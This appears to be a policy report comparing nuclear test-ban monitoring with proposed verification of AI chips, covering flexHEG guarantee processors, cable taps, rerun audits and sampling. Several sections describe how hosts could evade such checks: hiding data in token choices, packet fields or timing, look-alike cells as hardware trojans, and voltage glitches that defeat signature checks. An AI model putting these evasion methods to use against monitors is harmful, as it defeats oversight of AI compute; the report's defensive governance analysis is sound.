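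### Why China's stations took so long

China signed the treaty in 1996, but its stations took about two decades to join the network fully.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| By January 2014 | Chinese stations begin sending data to Vienna |
| December 2016 | The CTBTO certifies the first Chinese station, for radionuclides, at Lanzhou |
| September to December 2017 | It certifies radionuclide stations at Guangzhou and Beijing and primary seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou |
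| 2018 | Data from all five certified stations stop |
| August 2019 | Data from the five stations resume |
| August 2026 | Six facilities have certification, four more are installed, one is under construction and one is planned |

The dates come from four CTBTO sources: a release that Scoop carried in 2014, *First station certified in China* (2016), a 2017 summary, and *Country Profiles*. The sixth certified station, at Kunming, monitors infrasound.

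Part of the delay was political. The South China Morning Post reported that China had been especially wary of providing radionuclide data. Those data can reveal reactor activity as well as nuclear tests, as the xenon measurements in Freiburg did, so a cautious government might hesitate to share them even if it had no test to hide. Another part was administrative, because a station needs an operating contract as well as working instruments.

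The United States and the CTBTO gave different explanations for the gap in data from China's stations in 2018 and 2019. An American compliance report accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data", according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* quotes a CTBTO spokeswoman, who said that transmission stopped after the stations had completed testing and certification, and resumed once the organisation and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts for the next stage. She said there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

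Arms Control Today's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* called the gap part of the normal certification process. That seems generous, because five working stations sent nothing for at least seven months. The two accounts are compatible, since a host can withhold data to get better terms. But the spokeswoman's explanation counts against the suspicion that China turned the stations off to hide particular tests. Piotrowski (2026), *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, mentions an allegation that China was blocking its seismic data in 2020, but this is doubtful because the spokeswoman said the flow had become almost continuous before then.

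### Silence as a warning

There is a good argument that these episodes show monitoring at work. When a host cuts the connection, other governments learn that something may be wrong, and they can ask questions, point satellites at the area and look harder at data from neighbouring countries. The halt in data from Dubna was noticeable only because a station there had been sending it.

How strong the warning is depends on how often stations go silent for innocent reasons:

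odds of a violation after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the host is cheating / chance of silence if it is not)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a host is carrying out a secret test in a particular week, and that a cheating host would silence its station half the time. If an honest host's station is silent 5 per cent of the time, silence raises the odds of a secret test tenfold, to about one in 100. If it is silent 25 per cent of the time, as the early xenon machines were, the odds only double. A violation is still unlikely in both cases, but the tenfold increase would justify an urgent enquiry and the doubling might not. Reliable equipment therefore produces more data and makes a refusal to send data more informative. A contract that leaves no gap between certification and routine operation has the same effect.

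A warning also has to come early enough to act on. The Open Skies members had seen Russia stop its flights and restrict inspectors, yet Carnegie says they seem to have been caught by surprise when the confrontation escalated. They could see that cooperation was failing but had little to offer to keep Russia in the treaty.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In the latest dispute, the monitoring data did arrive. In late October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he later claimed that Russia and China were testing. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had concealed it by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less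 of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, sets this reply beside a statement from 17 February. In that statement, CTBTO (2026) said that the network had detected "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, far below its 500-tonne threshold, and that its data were not enough to establish their cause.

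The statements are consistent, but many readers of the first must have concluded that the network had recorded nothing. The second was more useful because it gave the time and approximate locations, which outside seismologists could compare with their own records. The two positions are about 60 kilometres apart, though estimates from such weak signals can have large errors.

The American case relies on the same network. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a signal at a station in Kazakhstan that corresponded to a magnitude of 2.75. He called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said it did not look like mining, according to the Star Tribune. Russia's mission in Vienna called this reading of the monitoring data a strained interpretation of fragments, News.ru reported. In these exchanges the two sides disagreed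 about what the recording meant, but neither argued that the seismometer was faulty or that someone had altered its output.

Independent specialists were more cautious than either side. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from the region with strong compressional waves (which push and pull the rock along their path) relative to shear waves (which move it sideways). Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but earthquakes can sometimes appear to produce it too, particularly when analysts have only one good station. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the satellite images either.

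Piotrowski points out that even firm proof of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear, because a large conventional blast at the test site could also explain the signal. He adds that the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test in 1997.

Decoupling makes the problem harder. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that puts the reduction in apparent yield at a factor of up to 70 in salt but only 20 to 40 in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur. For a 300-tonne explosion:

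300 / 20 = 15 tonnes

300 / 40 = 7.5 tonnes

Both are far below the network's global threshold. Near a known test site, however, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Two specialists at Livermore estimated in 2020 that this comparison could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less. So the network may well record a decoupled test that no one can confidently identify. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has been trying to improve the comparison by setting off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test.

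The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve ambiguous signals. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia. Inspectors cannot go to Lop Nur until China and the United States, among others, have ratified the treaty. Evidence can also decay during the delay. Any xenon-133 from June 2020 decayed long ago, although a cavity and longer-lived radioactive debris could still be underground.

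## Proposed verification modules for AI chips

Training an AI model produces no signal as distinctive as the tremors from a nuclear test. A rival government can photograph a data center from a satellite and estimate how much power it draws, but it cannot tell from this whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitoring party's task in two. The monitoring party has to check that the host did the work it declared and that this work follows the rules. It also has to check that the host has declared all its work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not cover smaller users.

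A chip's location is probably the easiest thing to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds / 2

A reply after four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the host could make it seem nearer only by copying the chip's secret key into a computer close to the server.

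The amount of computing is simple arithmetic once the monitoring party knows how hard the chips worked. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses agreements based on a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, four runs of that size would exceed it if they trained one model, but not if they trained four separate ones. The monitoring party therefore needs to know what the chips were used for.

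Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a single chip in a huge training run may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplication. They nevertheless propose checking the hardware, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a very concentrated supply chain. A national regulator could ask cloud companies what their customers do, but rival states may have no intermediary that both would allow to look so deeply into their AI programmes. In that case, they would need a module that both trust.

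### Talks without a treaty

As of December 2026, no treaty with this kind of verification is in force. American and Chinese officials have focused on the more modest aim of warning each other about accidents. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

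In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions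 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

AI companies have shown more interest in verification. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds such tools. On 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, met American officials about a domestic accord they had signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. This may reassure Americans, but Beijing would be unlikely to rely on auditors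 hired by the companies they inspect.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On 24 November, Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which considers how the US and China could develop verification technology that both trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### A guard processor beside the chip

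The most detailed proposal for a verification module is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the subject of a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines the basic design. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a smaller chip called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can examine the data and instructions passing in either direction. It checks them against a rule and signs a certificate stating, for example, that the host trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations. The certificate can leave the data centre while the model and the exact figures stay inside.

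How much the processor can examine depends on which connection it sits on. Petrie and Aarne's rough figures for Nvidia's H100 chip are 3,000 gigabytes a second between the chip and its memory, 900 over fast links to nearby chips, and 128 out towards the wider network. The network connection is the easiest to guard. Data centres already have a replaceable network card there, and Petrie and Aarne think another manufacturer could supply one that doubles as the guarantee processor. The card would miss data that stay on the fast links, but it could also read the chip's memory directly.

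Whatever leaves the enclosure has to be encrypted, or someone could read or alter it on the cable. Petrie and Aarne estimate 75 operations for each byte, on a chip that can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

This gives about 0.5 per cent for the network connection, 3 per cent for the fast links and 11 per cent for the memory. The encryption also lets the guarantee processors control which chips work together, because a chip without the right key cannot read another's data. The processors can therefore add up a training run spread over thousands of chips.

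The module could help establish what the chip was computing by taking a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its memory at random moments. The host would later show an auditor the full contents, with the code and data that lead from one memory state to the next. A host unwilling to reveal its model to an auditor could instead declare each step of the calculation to the guarantee processor, which would check the steps. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

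The module would accept a change to its rules only if enough members of a named group had signed it. The group could be several states or the chip's owner alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each module should have to install an update about every three months, or else stop its chip from working. This gets security fixes to every module, but states could then shut down data centres merely by failing to agree on the next update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

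### Reporting, blocking and the enclosure

A module can be limited to reporting, or it can also block forbidden work. A blocking module might halt a training run that exceeds a threshold, or require a current licence for large computations.

The choice between reporting and blocking affects the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a module that reports, because a host that wants to stay in the agreement will avoid leaving traces of tampering. A module that blocks has to work even against a host that has openly abandoned the agreement and doesn't care whether tampering is detected, so its enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the module.

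One way to detect tampering is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls and keep measuring its resistance, which changes if someone drills through. If the resistance changes, the module could erase its signing key or destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. Another design derives the key from the mesh's electrical properties, so breaking the mesh destroys the key and no battery is needed. But the key takes seconds to generate, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

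Heat makes a sealed box difficult, because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts and air or liquid has to carry this away through the wall. Enclosing a whole rack is simpler than enclosing each chip, but racks need repairs. If each of 72 chips had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be:

1 − 0.98^72 ≈ 77%

Technicians would have to open most racks every year, or the owner could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

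### Watching the cables instead

Some designs require no changes to the AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, just inside the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the monitoring party, while the host keeps the original data for later checks.

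The host might worry that the device sends out more than hashes, so an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no software, gives the host a copy of the light sent to the monitoring party. The host can calculate the expected hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Optical isolators prevent the host from using its branch to interfere with the monitoring party's branch.

The monitoring party, conversely, worries that the host will smuggle out the results of secret work. Internet traffic contains numbers that computers choose freely, such as the starting number of a connection, and these can carry a hidden message. The device replaces them, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues trace partly to a 1984 paper by Simmons, the Sandia mathematician. The host and the monitoring party generate the replacements jointly, as they could the random numbers in a station's signatures, because a fixed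 rule for choosing them would make connections easy for outsiders to hijack. The device also changes the timing of messages, since a pattern of short and long gaps can encode data too.

With this arrangement, the two states don't have to trust the same processor. But the device covers only traffic at the data centre's edge. A host could still train a secret model inside, though it would have trouble getting the model out. Cankaya and colleagues say that further taps on the cables between chips could help.

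Power meters offer a separate check. If the declared work should have kept the chips busy for 70 per cent of the day but they drew full power throughout, the host would have to explain the other 30 per cent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Its recordings cover training, answering requests and work unrelated to AI. Some include bursts of training hidden within a period when the chip was supposedly only answering requests, the kind of cheating a monitoring party would most want to catch.

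### A declared workload from start to finish

In this example, a data centre declares that it only answers customers' requests with one approved model. It handles ten million requests a day, and each answer has 500 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

1. The host gives the monitoring party a hash of the approved model. The hash identifies the model without revealing it.
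2. For each request, the module computes a hash of a record that contains the request and the answer. It then signs a commitment:

   commitment = signature of (hash of the record, time, running number)

3. The monitoring party receives the commitments. At 32 bytes each, a day's hashes take up 320 megabytes. The host keeps the records themselves. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each token at about 200 bytes, so the records come to roughly a terabyte a day.
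4. The monitoring party picks 3,200 running numbers at random. The host could not have predicted which ones, and it can no longer change the records.
5. The host sends those records and the model, in encrypted form, to a small computing facility that both states have examined. The facility checks the hashes and runs the model again on the same requests.
6. The facility tells the monitoring party only how many answers matched.

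If a fraction f of the records is false and the monitoring party tests k of them:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance that 3,200 tests include at least one false record is 96 per cent, whatever the total number of records. If only 100 of the day's ten million records were false, the chance would be about 3 per cent in one day but 62 per cent over 30 days of such tests.

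To check declared training, the facility would start from one saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved version. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an international technical body coordinate reruns. Chips whose use the body could not verify would have to stay switched off.

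Reruns on AI chips do not always produce exactly the same answer. The chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit and sometimes the next token. The facility must therefore tolerate small differences, and a host can hide information in them. If the host could choose freely between two acceptable tokens once in every 100, the day's five billion tokens would carry 50 million hidden bits, or about six megabytes. At that rate, the host would need more than 400 years to send out a one-terabyte model, but could send out a short program in a few minutes.

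The table lists what each state has to trust in the example.

| Component | What the host must trust | What the monitoring party must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Module on the cables | It sends out nothing except commitments | It covers all the traffic and computes the hashes correctly |
| Signing key and enclosure | Nobody else can sign false commitments in the module's name | The host cannot extract the key or open the enclosure unnoticed |
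| Building and cables | Inspectors have not planted a device of their own | No cable or radio link bypasses the module |
| AI chips in the data centre | The supplier has not added a hidden function | Little, as long as the rerun uses other chips |
| Host's stored records | Its own staff keep them safe | Nothing, because altered records no longer match their hashes |
| Choice of samples | Little, because the records stay confidential | The host cannot predict it |
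| Rerun facility, with its chips, software and staff | No copy of the model or customers' data gets out | It runs the test properly and reports every mismatch |
| List of data centres | Nothing | The host has no large data centre that is missing from the list |

The network design removes the need for jointly trusted processors at the data centre's edge, but the rerun facility still needs them because both sides depend on the same chips there. That facility is a much smaller place to guard than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the remaining tasks.

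### Joint design and inspection

Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to make a flexHEG module acceptable to rival states. They could adopt an existing security chip after an international review. This would be quick, but commercial products usually face weaker attackers, and reviewers may miss a subtle flaw planted during design. Alternatively, engineers from the rival states could design a module together from scratch and justify every choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie favour joint design most strongly for the enclosure, because physical protection is harder to verify mathematically than a processor's logic.

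If the states couldn't work together, two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and all data would pass through both. The module would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden function in one processor would be little help in cheating. But either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output, which is a serious drawback if the chips run something important. The blocs would also need an enclosure that both trust, perhaps a box from one bloc inside a box from the other.

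A sound design still leaves the factory to worry about. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc there, assign finished modules to customers at random, and subject about one in 1,000 to thorough testing, including detailed images of the chip's circuits. If someone slipped n altered modules into production:

chance that testers pick at least one = 1 − 0.999^n

The chance of detecting tampering is 0.1 per cent if one module is altered, 63 per cent if 1,000 are and over 99 per cent if 5,000 are. Such checks suit a rule against large secret training runs, because a host would have to compromise many chips to break it. They do little to protect a valuable model from theft, because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, one compromised module may be enough to steal it.

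### Prototypes and timetables

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG modules ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished a wave of new data centres. Their own estimate for modules built into the chip is much later. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI work:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

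If a chip-maker began serious work in January 2027, the modules would be in general use between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. A replacement network card could come sooner, but it would be easier to separate from the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists flexHEG and on-chip meters that count operations among the mechanisms that still need research and development. It finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are generally the least ready. Cankaya and colleagues are more optimistic about their network device. They expect a demonstration model to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. A device that has to resist a hostile government would need much more work.

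By 2025 there was a flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power use in detail. Amodo is using a rack of H200 chips to build a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. This is the right way to test security equipment, because a builder can easily overlook the weakness that an attacker would try first. Amodo's account includes no results from either project.

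### Objections and replies

The main engineering objection is that a government that physically holds a device can probably break into it. Petrie and Aarne largely accept this, writing that states can likely defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is not publicly known. When they wrote, only four products held the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140. The makers reveal little about how the protection works, and a module that rival states have to examine cannot rely on such secrecy.

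They reply that a host would have to break into thousands of modules without leaving traces on any of them, while inspectors visited and foreign intelligence agencies looked for signs of the effort. This is a reasonable answer for a limit on large training runs, but it would fail if the host found an inexpensive electronic attack that worked on every module at once. Software protection on today's chips is weaker. Petrie and Aarne describe a known attack in which briefly changing the voltage while a device checks its firmware's signature makes the device accept a false signature.

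Cankaya and colleagues are sceptical of any chip that both sides must trust. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who interferes with a chip's design or manufacture. Such an attacker can alter the materials inside individual transistors, which no software update can repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the outputs of processors from several manufacturers, or using reprogrammable chips, whose uniform structure makes physical changes easier to spot. These measures would make an attack harder, but relying on fewer trusted chips, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, seems safer where it is possible.

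A module could also give somebody too much power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power, especially when the device can also switch chips off. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement. A state could also insist on modules that only report. The state would give up automatic enforcement, but no foreign government could use the modules to switch off its data centres.

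Sceptics of a treaty doubt that the United States and China want one. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. In the same May 2026 article, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

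*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with export controls, which could test methods that a treaty might use later. This would provide practical experience before any agreement is reached. It could also confirm Chinese suspicions, because Beijing would first encounter the technology as a way to enforce American restrictions.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs an agreement. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States could slow down somewhat and keep its lead. But this argument depends on the lead lasting, and a slowdown without an agreement would give neither government any assurance about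 what the other is doing.

Baker and colleagues point out that a model could be dangerous even if a monitoring party established beyond doubt that it used fewer operations than the treaty's limit. They also expect hosts to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could begin with much less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

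## Which treaty practices would work for AI chips

### Agreed performance limits

Open Skies members could agree on a 30-centimetre limit on image resolution because each side could measure it in a photograph and because the host feared finer detail. A similar limit would work for the data a verification module sends out. A treaty could allow a fixed number of hashes a day in a fixed format, and the host could check its own copy of the outgoing signal against that allowance without understanding how the module works.

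A limit on the AI work itself is harder to write. The usual proposal is a maximum number of operations for training a model. The Open Skies limit of 30 centimetres on image resolution means the same today as it did in 1992, but a fixed number of operations allows more capable models as developers find ways to get more out of each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways around such a threshold. A developer can improve an existing model with further training, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, or let a finished model work longer on each question. Members would have to revise the number regularly, much as CTBT members can revise their operational manuals without amending the treaty.

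Arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the broader objection that AI has no equivalent for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. This is convincing for a rule against models that could help design a weapon, because experts don't agree on how to measure that ability. It is much less convincing for a rule about how many chips ran and for how long, since those are physical quantities. A treaty would be easier to verify if it limited hardware and computing, though these are only rough guides to danger.

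### Why testing the output is not enough

Joint examination worked for film cameras because their performance depended mostly on parts that visiting experts could measure, and the result was visible in the picture. A chip's behaviour depends on every input it receives. Someone could build in a function that stays off until a secret 64-bit number arrives. Testers who tried a billion numbers a second would need up to:

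2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

For a 128-bit number, they would need about 10^22 years, so a module can pass every practical output test and still have a hidden function.

The alternative is to look at the circuit. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so they changed the design files instead and had an algorithm search for the differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble a circuit.

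*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the Bochum team's images and found that better images alone would not close the gap, contrary to the team's hopes. All four chips used sets of standard cells in which some pairs did different jobs but looked the same, or nearly the same, under the microscope. The 28-nanometre set had the most, with five pairs that the paper's method could not tell apart at all. The researchers also showed that swapping a few such cells in a processor design could defeat a security check, although they did not manufacture the altered chip.

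The result applies to one kind of imaging. More expensive methods, which also show how the manufacturer treated the silicon, might distinguish some of the pairs. But the researchers expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, and the newest AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres.

Designers can fix this problem by avoiding cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues did so in the 28-nanometre design, the circuit grew by only 0.013 per cent and used only 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

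Joint examination could therefore work for a module if the states changed what they examined. They would have to:

- study the design together before manufacture, because a chip that matches a corrupt design perfectly is still corrupt;
- ban look-alike cells and, if the module can still keep up with the traffic, choose an older manufacturing process with larger features;
- let inspectors destroy samples, which Open Skies forbids, because preparing a chip for the microscope ruins it.

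A small module with one job is much better suited to joint certification than an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. This is a good reason to prefer the approach in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, which proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned circuit with its design as an unsolved problem, even for a small module.

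### From a few aircraft to 300,000 modules

An Open Skies host can have up to ten people inspect a visiting aircraft for eight hours because few aircraft come. The same inspection for 300,000 modules would take:

300,000 × 10 people × 8 hours = 24 million hours

That would take about 15,000 people a year. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Modules would also run continuously, so there would be no set time to inspect them, as there is on the morning before an Open Skies flight.

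AI chip verification would have to use type certification, with random sampling instead of pre-flight inspection to catch units that differ from the certified one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors evaluate the chip design and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it.

If every test is reliable, the chance of finding at least one altered module is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the share of modules altered and k is the number tested. The same formula applies to checking a sample of records. If 1 per cent of modules are altered, 299 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 0.1 per cent are altered, inspectors need 2,995 tests for the same chance.

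Small samples are enough only when cheating is widespread. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing AI services, gives the example of an adversary who corrupts 10 per cent of 1,000 blocks of computation. Checking ten blocks gives a 65 per cent chance of detection. If the adversary corrupted only 1 per cent, the chance would fall below 10 per cent.

The right sample size therefore depends on the violation. Suppose a host with 300,000 modules has to alter 10,000 of them to hide a banned training run. Reliable tests on 89 randomly chosen modules would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered module. If the host needs to alter only one module, as it might to steal a model, even 2,995 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

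A real test also misses some altered modules. If it recognises an altered module with probability d, the formula becomes:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k

The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance. The 92.5 per cent column uses the Bochum success rate of 37 out of 40.

| Share of modules altered | Test always works | Works 92.5% of the time | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
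|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 323 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,238 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

These figures are too optimistic for altered circuits, because they assume that every altered module gives the test a new chance to succeed. If all the altered modules contain the same change and the microscope cannot show it, testing more of them doesn't help. Suppose instead that there is a 92.5 per cent chance that the change is of a visible kind. With 1 per cent of modules altered:

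chance of finding at least one = 0.925 × (1 − 0.99^k)

With 299 tests the chance is about 88 per cent, and no number of tests can raise it above 92.5 per cent. An attacker who knew which cells look alike could make the first factor much smaller. Once inspectors are testing a few hundred modules, improving the test would probably help more than testing more modules.

False alarms are also a problem. At the Bochum rate of about one for every 3,000 cells, a module with 30 million cells would produce about 10,000. Comparing several modules would help, because dust falls in different places on each one, while a deliberate change is likely to recur.

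How many modules are altered also depends on who alters them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even a government would struggle to modify thousands of finished chips one at a time, so it considers a change during design or manufacturing the more serious threat. Such a change could be in every module, in which case testing one module would be enough if the test could detect the change. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a harder case, in which a factory makes an altered version separately and mixes a few into a normal batch. Large samples are mainly useful for catching those few.

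The host must not be able to choose the sample or swap the modules in it. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name chips by their identifiers at short notice and that the operator give access to them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds that the chips could travel to a neutral site, since they usually sit in servers that are easy to remove. The inspector would first confirm the serial number, then look for signs of tampering. A host could copy a serial number onto a clean module, so the inspector should also verify that the module holds the right signing key.

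*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes something similar for export controls, with a reserve of replacement chips to keep the customer's servers running while a chip is away. The receiving posts would need secure storage and trained staff. A treaty would also have to count a missing module as a failed test, because otherwise the host could report the modules it had altered as lost.

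### Firmware that changes after approval

Open Skies members get 90 days' notice of a changed sensor, and they had 120 days to review Russia's data on its digital camera. Those periods are tolerable for equipment that changes every few years. But a module that needed new firmware every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would receive its next version before a 120-day review of the last one ended. Delay would also leave known security holes open.

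A ban on updates would not solve this. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, and a module would probably have flaws too. If its cryptography was permanently built into the hardware and became unsafe, the owner would have to replace the whole module.

The states could instead divide the module into two parts. A small part would never change, so experts could examine it thoroughly once. The rest would be a program whose source code every member received. Each government could compile the code itself and compute the hash of the result. The fixed part would sign the hash of whatever program was running, and the monitoring party could compare the two hashes.

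This check could cover all 300,000 modules every day without a visit, which is better than anything Open Skies inspectors have for the software on an aircraft. Nvidia's H100 chip already works in a similar way, with keys fused in by the manufacturer. It checks the signature on its firmware when it starts and can report what it is running. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers, and they do not protect the chip from physical attack by its owner. Inspectors would therefore still need to physically inspect a sample of the modules.

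The monitoring party can use the hash to check which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. Reviewers still have to read the code, so it has to be short enough to read within weeks.

### Independent suppliers and signed data

The xenon trials worked because rival laboratories could measure the same air and compare results. This method suits modules even better, because two modules that receive the same traffic should produce identical hashes, whereas the xenon machines could differ by 10 or 20 per cent without anyone suspecting a fault. If the modules only reported, inspectors could investigate a difference without shutting down the data centre.

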